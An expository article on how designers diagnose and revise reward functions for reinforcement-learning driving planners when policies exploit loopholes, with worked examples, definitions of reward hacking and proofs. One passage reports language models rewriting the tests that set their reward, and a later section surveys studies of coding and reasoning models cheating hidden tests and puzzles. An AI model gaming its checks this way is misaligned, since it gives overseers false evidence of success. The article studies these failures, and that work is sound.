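# How reward functions for learned planners are revised when policies exploit them

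## Rewards, performance metrics and the revision loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment. A reward function assigns a number to each action, and a learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps its observations to actions.

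Designers usually write the reward function by hand, and it seldom expresses everything they want. A policy can therefore receive more reward for behaviour that does worse at the task than for the behaviour they intended. Such behaviour is an exploit, and the feature of the reward function that makes it possible is a loophole. Designers who find an exploit normally change the reward function and train again. A change made after watching a trained policy is a reward revision. It may alter the reward's terms, their weights, their bounds or the conditions that end each attempt at the task during training.

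In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained policies for simulated driving on an existing reward from a driving system named Roach. It rewarded the car at every moment for being close to a desired speed. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car received this reward for as long as the light stayed red. Lights in the simulator often stay red for a long time and green for a short time. Some policies learned to stand still when the light turned green and wait for the next red.

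### How a policy learns from reward

Time in reinforcement learning runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which for a car might comprise its position and speed, the positions of other vehicles and the colour of the next traffic light. The agent, which often observes only part of the state, chooses an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The environment moves to a new state and the reward function returns a number for the transition. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

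$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*).

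The discount factor can determine which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose a car receives 10 for reaching its destination after 300 steps and nothing on the way, while a car that idles receives 0.01 at each of those steps. Without discounting, the drive is worth 10 and idling is worth 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, the drive is worth about 0.49 and idling about 0.95, so training favours the car that never moves. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) leave rewards undiscounted when they compare such outcomes, and treat discounting as an aid to the learning algorithm that should not be part of the task. Designers can also use discounting deliberately. Jaeger and colleagues' reward has no bonus for arriving early, because discounting already favours earlier reward.

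Most of the driving policies discussed here are trained with policy-gradient methods, particularly Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. PPO runs the current policy and records what happens. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each state. If an action led to a better return than the critic estimated, PPO adjusts the policy network to make that action more probable in that state. If the return was worse, PPO makes the action less probable. In principle, the recordings support only one adjustment, because they come from the policy as it was before the change. PPO makes several adjustments from them anyway to save simulation time, but it limits how far the policy can move before it discards them and collects new ones.

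This procedure refers to the task only through the reward. PPO also learns only from actions the policy has tried, and it changes the policy in small steps. It can therefore settle in a local optimum, where no small change to the policy increases the reward, although a different policy would get a higher reward.

### Planning policies and driving simulators

A planning policy chooses a vehicle's or robot's course of action, usually from a processed description of the scene. For driving, Li and colleagues list the vehicle's state, surroundings and route among the inputs. The output may be a decision such as a lane change, a trajectory for other software to follow, or steering and acceleration commands. Jaeger and colleagues give their policy an overhead picture of the scene in which the simulator has labelled every object correctly. The policy therefore can't misidentify objects, so a designer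 who sees it drive badly can look for the cause in the reward and the training.

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the open-source simulator of the same name. The simulator renders towns with traffic lights, pedestrians and other cars, and it supplies exact positions, speeds and collision records that designers can use in a reward. Driving agents on its public leaderboard drive a series of routes with staged hazards.

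nuPlan is a simulator built on recordings of real traffic. The other vehicles either replay what they did in the recording or react to the car through a simple driver model, and each simulation lasts 15 seconds. Its closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and averages progress, time to collision, compliance with the speed limit and comfort, with a score of zero for any run that contains a serious failure such as a collision.

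Route completion is the percentage of a prescribed route that the car covers. The driving score, the main measure on CARLA's leaderboard, is route completion multiplied by an infraction penalty, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) describes a version in which the penalty starts at 1.0 and is multiplied by a number below 1 for each infraction. A car that covers 80% of its route and ends with a penalty of 0.5 scores 40.

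### The designer's measure and the trained reward

Designers judge a finished policy by a performance metric, which Knox and colleagues define as a function that assigns each policy a number and so ranks all policies. A reward function assigns a number to a single step. The two agree if the designers judge policies by their expected return, but driving researchers have mostly trained policies on one quantity and judged them by another.

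In the first CARLA experiments, the reward differed from the performance metrics. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a policy on a weighted sum of five terms, which rewarded speed and distance covered towards the goal and penalised collision damage, overlap with the pavement and overlap with the opposite lane. They judged the policy by the share of episodes in which it reached its destination in time and by the distance it drove between infractions. In the town and weather used for training, with other cars and pedestrians present, it reached the destination in 7% of episodes, against 83% for a network trained to imitate human drivers. Yet it drove 17.8 km per collision with a pedestrian, against 6.35 km for the imitator, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues thought the large penalty for hitting pedestrians might explain. They attributed the low success rate to the difficulty of urban driving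 and the few algorithm settings they were able to try, not to the reward.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the relation between reward and metric an exact form. They took the designer's measure, which they called fitness, as given, and asked which reward function would produce the agent with the highest expected fitness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) states this reward design problem as

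$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that the learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces by training on reward $R$ in environment $M$, and $F$ is the designer's score for that policy. Because the reward affects the score only through the resulting policy, a reward function can be the best available even if its values bear little resemblance to $F$.

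Singh and colleagues simulated an animal on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The function that simply rewarded not being hungry did very poorly. The best one penalised a hungry animal slightly more if it was also thirsty (−0.05 against −0.01), and every function that beat the best purely hunger-based one included a penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because some functions made relief from thirst so valuable that the animal exploited them by keeping itself well watered and not eating often enough.

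The best reward also depends on the learner. Singh and colleagues used Q-learning, an algorithm that converges on the best policy for any reward if it has unlimited experience. Their animal lived for only 75,000 steps, and the penalty for thirst helped it learn within that time. A reward that is best for one combination of learning algorithm, settings and environment may therefore stop being the best when any of these changes.

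The driving metric itself usually makes a poor reward because it is sparse, with a score available only when the route ends. Early in training, a policy steers almost at random and rarely gets far, so most episodes score close to zero and PPO has little basis for distinguishing them. Even after a good drive, a single number at the end doesn't show which of several thousand actions led to it. Jaeger and colleagues note that early driving policies trained on simple rewards, such as forward speed with the episode ending upon an infraction, succeeded only on roads without other traffic.

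Designers therefore add shaping terms, which are reward components meant to make learning easier and which form no part of the goal. They also replace the distant goal with something they can measure at every step. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that driving researchers often substitute distance travelled or current speed for arrival at the destination, and pointed out that a car can collect either while driving away from it. Knox and colleagues identified shaping in 13 of 19 published driving rewards. Examples were payments for staying near the centre of the lane and for keeping away from other vehicles, and a penalty for changing lanes. Each describes how a good driver usually behaves, and each is wrong on occasion: the penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian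 more room. A reward that stands in for what the designers want in this way, and may differ from it, is a proxy reward. (One restricted technique, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policies unchanged.)

A designer can keep the reward closer to the metric than this. Jaeger and colleagues rewarded their policy as it completed each portion of the route, reduced the reward during minor infractions and ended the episode at major ones. This is close to giving the policy its driving score incrementally.

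Performance metrics also have loopholes. CARLA's maintainers found that leaderboard participants could raise their driving scores by stopping early. For example, if each infraction multiplies the score by 0.6, a car that stops after 60% of the route without an infraction scores 60, but it would score only 36 if it finished the route with two infractions. To remove this incentive, the maintainers replaced the exponential penalty with a linear one.

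### The revision loop

Singh and colleagues could try every candidate reward because their simulated animal lived on a small grid. Jaeger and colleagues needed 32 hours on one graphics processor to train a policy on Roach's reward with its original settings. At that rate, trying 3,240 driving rewards one after another would take almost twelve years. Designers instead try a few rewards and use each result to choose the next. Knox and colleagues call this procedure trial-and-error reward design. It has five steps, and all eight driving teams who described their process to Knox and colleagues had followed it.

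1. Propose a reward. The designer writes down terms, weights, bounds and the conditions that end an episode, often starting from somebody else's published reward.
2. Train a policy on it, with a chosen algorithm and for a chosen number of steps.
3. Observe the policy. The designer computes the performance metric, watches recorded episodes and looks at how much each reward term contributed to the return.
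4. Diagnose what went wrong. Poor behaviour may be exactly what the reward pays for, or training may have failed to find the behaviour that pays better.
5. Revise the reward in accordance with the diagnosis, and return to the second step.

Language models can now do much of the proposing and revising, but the order of work stays the same.

Others can learn from a revision only if the designer records the old reward, the observed behaviour, the diagnosis, the change and the result. Jaeger and colleagues report all five for the car at the green light.

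| Entry | The green-light case |
|---|---|
| Old reward | Roach's sum of terms, which included closeness to a desired speed, position and orientation |
| Observed behaviour | Some policies waited through green lights, and even later ones approached green lights more slowly than usual |
| Diagnosis | A car standing at a red light collected the speed payment at every step, and green phases were short |
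| Change | A new reward based on route completion, of which a car can collect only 100% |
| Result | A lower driving score than with the old reward at a mini-batch size of 256, and a higher one at 1,024 |

The mini-batch size is the number of recorded steps that PPO uses for each network update. Readers who saw the result at only one of the two sizes would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The change also replaced the whole reward function at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing the reward for speed.

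A usable record therefore includes the training set-up, especially the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the duration of a time step. Step duration matters because a reward of 0.1 per step gives 1 per second at ten steps a second and 2 per second at twenty, while the penalty for a collision stays the same. Halving the step therefore halves the collision penalty relative to the reward earned per second. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully reported its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and step duration. They had to write to the researchers for the details missing from the other nine.

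## Telling an exploit from a training failure

Suppose a simulated car stops on a motorway on-ramp and stays there while traffic flows past. Waiting may earn more reward than merging, in which case the reward function needs revision. Or merging may earn more, but training has failed to find a policy that does it.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports an exploit by policies that were rewarded for the average speed of all traffic. Some policies stopped their cars on the ramp, and the reward rose because the many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down for merging vehicles. *Act to Reason* (2021) reports a training failure in which cars learning to merge also got stuck on the ramp, even after the traffic had started to move again, but the average reward fell. The learning algorithm kept trying random actions, the cars got moving, and the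 reward recovered.

An exploit has to meet two conditions. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the current reward $R$, and $F(\pi)$ its score on the performance metric. The observed behaviour is an exploit if

$$J_R(\pi_{\text{obs}}) > J_R(\pi_{\text{int}}) \quad \text{and} \quad F(\pi_{\text{obs}}) < F(\pi_{\text{int}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{int}}$ is a policy that behaves as the designer intended. If only the first inequality holds, the policy has found a solution at least as good as the one the designer had in mind. If only the second holds, the policy does the task badly for some reason other than higher pay.

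### Failures that look like exploits

When Jaeger and colleagues trained a policy on Roach's reward with a large mini-batch size, it converged to a local optimum. The car stood still on many routes, where it received the reward for position and orientation but missed much of the reward for speed.

Too little training can produce the same behaviour, but in that case the return is still rising when training stops. Stopping too early can also hide an exploit. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) followed two language models that were learning to write programs and could also rewrite the tests that determined their reward. In roughly the first ten training steps, both models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs usually failed the new ones. From then until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems properly. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time successfully, so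 a designer who had stopped at step 20 would have wrongly concluded that they had given up cheating. The same sequence appeared in all five training runs of each model.

When the simulator is at fault, the policy collects reward in a way the simulator should not allow. Pan and colleagues trained agents on the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river, and rewarded them for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents triggered a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running, so they earned a high reward without flying anywhere. Fixing the bug would remove this behaviour without changing the reward function.

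### Comparing returns

A designer can usually tell an exploit from a training failure by computing the returns of the observed and intended behaviour under the current reward. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this the Optimization Verification test and illustrates it with a helicopter that must land with its engine off. The trained policy lands more roughly than a human pilot, so the designer scores both landings with the same reward function. If the pilot's landing earns more, the reward ranks the two correctly and the learning algorithm has failed to find the better one. If it earns the same or less, the reward is at fault.

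| Result of the comparison | Further observation | Diagnosis | First thing to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour earns more | It would also work in a correct simulator | Exploit | The reward |
| Observed behaviour earns more | It depends on an error in the simulator | Simulator fault | The simulator |
| Intended behaviour earns more | Return is still rising | Too little training | The length of training |
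| Intended behaviour earns more | Return has levelled off | Local optimum | Exploration or the algorithm's settings |

Each comparison diagnoses only one error. Ng recommends repeating the test over many errors and counting how many each part of the system caused. A driving policy might exploit the reward at traffic lights and be undertrained at roundabouts, and a single average over whole routes would not separate the two problems.

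A new penalty may be the wrong remedy when the intended behaviour already earns more. For example, a designer might penalise a car for standing still when driving already earns more reward. The penalty would not change which behaviour ranks higher, and it would also apply when the car waits at a red light. It may still help if it reduces the reward for standing still enough that the policy leaves its local optimum. But the designer then has to keep an extra term in the reward, which longer training or more exploration would not require.

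It isn't always clear whether a behavior is an exploit or a training failure. Jaeger and colleagues describe waiting at green lights both as an exploit and as a local minimum. In many of their training runs the policy eventually stopped waiting, which suggests that driving on produced more reward, but a trace of the behavior remained.

### What the comparison requires, and when it is inconclusive

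The test requires an example of the intended behaviour, which may come from a recording of a human, a scripted controller or an earlier policy. Ng points out that the example need not be optimal, only better than what the policy does. The designer must run the example in the same environment and score it with the same reward code.

The example of good driving should also rely only on information the policy has. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner for CARLA, completed every route in Jaeger and colleagues' evaluation, but it knows in advance which staged hazard will occur and with what parameters. If it earned a higher return than a learned policy, the difference might come only from that knowledge, and the designer would wrongly blame the learning algorithm.

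Even if the intended behaviour earns more reward than the learned one, a third behaviour that training has not yet reached may earn more than both. A designer who frees a car from a local optimum should therefore repeat the test on the car's new behaviour.

Discounting can change which behaviour earns more reward. In the idling car example, driving earns more above a discount factor of about 0.993 and idling earns more below it. A designer who trained at 0.99 but compared undiscounted returns would conclude that the optimiser was stuck, although it was correctly maximising the discounted return. Computing both returns helps catch this mistake. If they rank the behaviours differently, the discount factor or the timing of the rewards is the likely cause, and neither more training nor more exploration will help.

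Returns are also noisy, because traffic varies and a policy may sample its actions at random. Training adds more variation. Jaeger and colleagues trained each policy five times and evaluated each result three times. With Roach's original settings, the driving score averaged 22, with a standard deviation of 14 across training runs. Comparing one episode of each behaviour would therefore mean little. The designer should run both behaviours many times from the same starting situations, and treat the test as inconclusive if the difference in mean return is small relative to its uncertainty.

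### The boat that circled for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known exploit, which came from an agent trained on the score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

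The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

OpenAI also reports that the agent scored higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. Circling therefore earned more than even the best racing would have, so it was an exploit, and more training would only have made the boat better at it. The comparison with human players could not show this by itself, because a better racer might have beaten the agent. OpenAI compares total scores rather than discounted returns, but both circling and racing collect points throughout the episode, so discounting is less likely to reverse their order than it would be if the reward came all at once at the end.

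Accounts differ on where the faulty reward came from. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, while OpenAI describes them as the game's own score. The return comparison has the same result either way, but the remedy differs. A designer who removes a shaping term still has a reward for finishing the race, whereas removing the game's score would leave no reward to train on.

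### Hackability over a set of policies

The test compares two behaviours. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when any two policies at all could produce such a conflict. They call two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in $\Pi$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

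Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. One reward can be the proxy and the other the true reward, which captures exactly what the designer wants. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return.

In one example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy can also be hackable because it ignores differences in value. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because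 cleaning the attic and bedroom gets a reward of 2 but is worth 2.5, while cleaning the kitchen gets a reward of 1 but is worth 3.

These rewards can be unhackable because the robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. But Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies may assign any probabilities to their actions, two rewards are unhackable over all such policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

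The proof is simplest if the robot may toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode to choose between two policies. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant across policies, they share a best policy and a worst one. The robot follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the expected return rises linearly under both rewards. Any other policy therefore has the same expected return as the mixture at some $\lambda = \alpha$ under the first reward and some $\lambda = \beta$ under the second. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, a mixture with $\lambda$ between them would do better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, which would make the rewards hackable. So $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

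Skalse and colleagues proved the same result for policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. They showed that it still holds if a designer ignores policies that earn little proxy reward, since training is unlikely to end with them, or considers only policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state. The theorem applies because each of these sets contains some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. But if the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

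A designer revising a reward can't rely on a finite list of policies, because PPO adjusts action probabilities by small amounts. Jaeger and colleagues designed their driving reward so that a perfect drive maximises both the reward and the driving score. Sharing a best policy doesn't make two rewards unhackable, though, because training produces imperfect drives, which the two may rank differently.

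The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. Under the definition, any disagreement between the true reward and the proxy, however small or unlikely to come up in training, makes the proxy hackable. This includes behaviour that is excellent by the true reward and poor by the proxy, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues say the definition is arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Almost every practical reward is hackable in this sense, both before and after a revision, so a designer can't use the label to judge whether a particular revision has helped.

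### Hacking relative to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition that most rewards do not fail automatically. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for this proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy:

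$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

Requiring a reward to correlate with the true reward excludes rewards that nobody would have thought reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. To count as an exploit, the result must also be worse than the base policy's.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in several environments, including Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation. The true reward was the negative of total commute time, the proxy was average speed, and the base policy was a standard model of human driving. Higher speeds went with shorter commutes as long as cars drove like humans. A policy trained on speed alone blocked the ramps, which human drivers rarely do, and the correlation no longer held. The true reward (in thousands) was −2.28 for the base policy, −57.38 for the policy trained on speed, and −0.93 for one trained directly on the true reward.

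A policy can meet this report's definition of an exploit without hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. For example, a car may hesitate at green lights because the proxy rewards it, but still drive better than the base policy, which sets their threshold for hacking. Their inequality also doesn't show why a policy fails. A barely trained policy may also fall below the base policy, so a designer still needs to compare returns under the proxy.

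The definition also suggests how to restrict the policies that training can reach. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be a new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ its gain in proxy reward, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}}{r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. $D$, a quantity known as the $\chi^2$ divergence, measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy in the states it visits and the actions it takes there. If the gain in proxy reward exceeds the term for this departure, the true reward must have improved as well.

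Comparing only actions can miss a policy's departure from the base policy. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose gradually moved far outside the healthy range. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised departures in both states and actions, the traffic policy achieved a true reward of −1.15, better than the base policy's. But they got that result with the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer who can't measure the true reward would not know which to choose.

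### Capability and sudden changes in behaviour

Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments on how exploitation depends on an agent's capability. They wrote nine proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic and glucose control, and for the video game Riverraid. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity in only part of the road network. The researchers trained policies on each proxy and evaluated them on a true reward that the researchers had chosen. To vary capability, they changed the number of parameters in the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

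For five of the nine proxies, larger networks achieved more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of these five, true reward fell abruptly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues called a phase transition. One of the four was the on-ramp, where small policies merged and slowed the other cars slightly, but policies above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. The small policies' merging was an example of the intended behaviour. The large policies achieved more proxy reward than the small ones, so stopping on the ramp was an exploit rather than a training failure.

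Training time and precision of control mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, one proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly. Larger networks did not lower the true reward under this proxy, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell. In the traffic environment, finer control over acceleration reduced the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

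The results depend on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the glucose simulation, they trained policies to reduce health risk but judged them by the cost of treatment to a poorer patient. Larger policies reduced the risk further but were judged worse because they used more insulin, which raised the cost. A doctor might have judged them better. The on-ramp result depends less on that choice, since few people would want a car that never joins the motorway.

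Designers may test a reward on a small network to save time, but because behavior can change suddenly with network size, a larger network may still exploit a reward that passed the test. Pan and colleagues tried to detect problematic policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each of their detectors performed poorly on at least one task. Their environments have since become a common test for remedies, including the preference-based reward repair in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025).

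Later evidence, mostly from language models, doesn't consistently show that more capable systems exploit more. In some experiments, researchers trained models of different sizes on the same exploitable reward, much as Pan and colleagues had done. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with a hacking rate of 8%, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families reached 45% to 50%. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found rates above 96% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and below 20% in smaller ones. But a third model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, never learned to exploit the reward, so size alone can't explain the difference.

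Tests of finished models often find fewer signs of exploitation in more capable models. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests, and found smaller gaps in stronger models, though none had a gap of zero. A weak model may fail hidden tests because it programs badly, so this measure doesn't fully separate exploits from incompetence. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less hacking in more capable reasoning models from Anthropic, but could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks.

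In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, and most cheated more as the games became harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) likewise found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks produced more on harder versions. It also found an exploit rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a model from the same family that had undergone additional reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats that comparison as suggestive but infers no general effect of scale from differences between models, because their training, prompting, architecture and tasks also differ.

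*SimHack* (2026) found that changing the training recipe for the same starting model could substantially alter when hacking began, and that a model that hacked more at the outset did not necessarily adopt hacking sooner. Repeated runs of the same recipe also differed. A designer who changes the network, the algorithm's settings or the length of training therefore has reason to compare returns again, even if the reward is unchanged.

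## Kinds of revision and the loopholes they can open

A designer who has found an exploit can penalize it, change a weight, give reward for progress instead of for being in a certain state, multiply terms instead of adding them, cap the total, end the episode, add a bonus for every step survived, or remove a term. Each revision also changes the return of many other behaviours.

Suppose a revision changes the return of a policy $\pi$ by $\Delta(\pi)$. It removes the exploit if the intended behaviour now earns more:

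$$J_R(\pi_{\text{int}}) + \Delta(\pi_{\text{int}}) > J_R(\pi_{\text{obs}}) + \Delta(\pi_{\text{obs}})$$

After a revision, another policy that does the task badly may still earn more than both the old exploit and the intended behaviour. Sometimes the revision itself has raised that policy's return. In other cases the policy already earned more than the intended behaviour, but the designer never saw it because the old exploit earned at least as much.

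### A car at a traffic light

In a hypothetical example, a car starts at a light that repeatedly turns green for one step and then red for nine. An episode ends when the car finishes its route or after 100 steps, whichever comes first, and rewards are not discounted. A car that leaves on a green step needs 20 steps to finish, including that one.

Version 1 of the reward gives 1 point for every step at the desired speed, and the desired speed is zero while the car faces a red light. A car that leaves at once gets 20 points, and a car that never leaves gets 90, one for each red step. A car that waits through eight green steps, leaves on the ninth and finishes on the last step of the episode gets 92, made up of 72 for waiting and 20 for driving.

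Version 2 subtracts $c$ for every step on which the car is stationary at a green light. Never leaving now earns $90 - 10c$, which is less than 20 only if $c$ exceeds 7. But leaving on the ninth green earns $92 - 8c$, which is less than 20 only if $c$ exceeds 9. A designer who checked only the car that never leaves might choose $c = 8$ and get a car that leaves late. A car that creeps forward a few centimetres at each green light still earns 90 whatever the value of $c$, because it is never stationary at green.

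Version 3 removes the reward for speed and gives a reward of 1 for each percent of the route completed, so the planner receives 100 for completing the route and 0 if it never leaves.

| Behaviour | Version 1 | Version 2, with $c = 8$ | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at the first green | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Leave at the ninth green | 92 | 28 | 100 |
| Never leave | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Creep at each green | 90 | 90 | Close to 0 |

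Under version 3, a car that leaves late still earns as much reward as one that leaves at once, because the undiscounted reward for distance doesn't depend on when the car covers it. With a discount factor below 1, leaving early earns more.

Now suppose that a crash ends the episode and costs $T$. A beginner who always crashes after 1% of the route earns $1 - T$. If $T$ is 10, that is −9, and standing still is better than trying. If the beginner instead completes the route with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes after 1%, its expected return is

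$$100p + (1-p)(1-T)$$

With $T = 10$, this is positive only if $p$ is above about 8%. A policy with a lower $p$ earns more by staying put, and it can't learn to drive that way.

A smaller $T$ would help the beginner, but even with $T = 10$, a car that crashes halfway earns 40, more than a parked car. Knox assumes in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that people would prefer the parked car, and $T$ must be above 50 for the reward to match that preference. The beginner would then have to finish about a third of its attempts before driving earned more than parking. A crash penalty that ranks these outcomes correctly can therefore make the task much harder to learn.

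### Adding a penalty

A penalty removes an exploit if it subtracts more reward than the exploit adds. The policy may then learn a slightly different behaviour that earns the same reward without triggering the penalty, or it may avoid the penalty by no longer attempting the task.

Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) reported the second problem in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained cars to drive alone around the tracks of Gran Turismo Sport, a PlayStation game with realistic physics, and rewarded them at each step for progress along the track's centre line. The cars ground along the walls in sharp curves instead of braking. The researchers then tried a fixed penalty for wall contact. Depending on the size of the penalty, the car either did not react to it or braked fully and stood still so as not to risk touching a wall.

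Their final reward makes the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{prog}} - c_w \lVert \mathbf{v}_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{during wall contact}$$

Here $r_t^{\text{prog}}$ is the progress made since the last step, $\mathbf{v}_t$ is the car's velocity and $c_w$ is a weight. Fuchs and colleagues chose this form because the acceleration lost by hitting a wall depends on the car's kinetic energy.

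The squared penalty also treats slow and fast cars differently. A car that slides along a wall at speed $v$ for a step of length $\Delta t$ makes about $v\,\Delta t$ of progress. Under a fixed penalty $k$, its net reward is $v\,\Delta t - k$, which is negative at any speed below $k/\Delta t$, so a slow beginner that keeps brushing the walls would lose reward at every touch. Under the squared penalty $c_w v^2$, the net reward is $v(\Delta t - c_w v)$. This stays positive at low speeds, so the car can learn to drive slowly and badly before it learns to drive fast. As speed rises, the penalty cancels a growing share of the progress.

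Fuchs and colleagues attributed the car's failure to brake partly to discounting. Their discount factors were 0.98 and 0.982, and the car chose an action ten times a second during training, so a reward three to four seconds away counted half as much as an immediate one. Braking gives up progress now to avoid a loss later, and discounting shrinks the later loss. The wall penalty was meant to compensate for this, so its proper size depends on the discount factor as well as on how bad it is to hit a wall.

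Cars trained with the squared penalty beat the fastest human lap in all three combinations of car and track, so the penalty did not prevent fast driving. In one combination, the car was 0.15 seconds faster than the best of more than 52,000 players. The evidence against fixed penalties is weaker, because Fuchs and colleagues describe those trials in one sentence and report neither the penalties they tried nor the lap times. A fixed penalty of intermediate size might also have worked.

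### Changing a weight

The simplest revision keeps every term and changes how much one of them counts. Let $A(\pi)$ be the expected total of what the reward pays for under policy $\pi$, and $C(\pi)$ the expected total of what it penalises, so that $J_w(\pi) = A(\pi) - wC(\pi)$. Suppose $\pi_1$ is the best policy at weight $w_1$ and $\pi_2$ is the best at a higher weight $w_2$. Each is at least as good as the other under its own weight:

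$$A(\pi_1) - w_1 C(\pi_1) \ge A(\pi_2) - w_1 C(\pi_2)$$

$$A(\pi_2) - w_2 C(\pi_2) \ge A(\pi_1) - w_2 C(\pi_1)$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(w_2 - w_1)(C(\pi_1) - C(\pi_2)) \ge 0$, so $C(\pi_2)$ is no larger than $C(\pi_1)$. The first inequality then implies that $A(\pi_2)$ is no larger than $A(\pi_1)$ if $w_1$ is not negative. So for the best policies, a heavier penalty never increases the penalised behaviour or the rewarded behaviour. If the penalty covers harmless events as well as harmful ones, a heavier weight discourages both.

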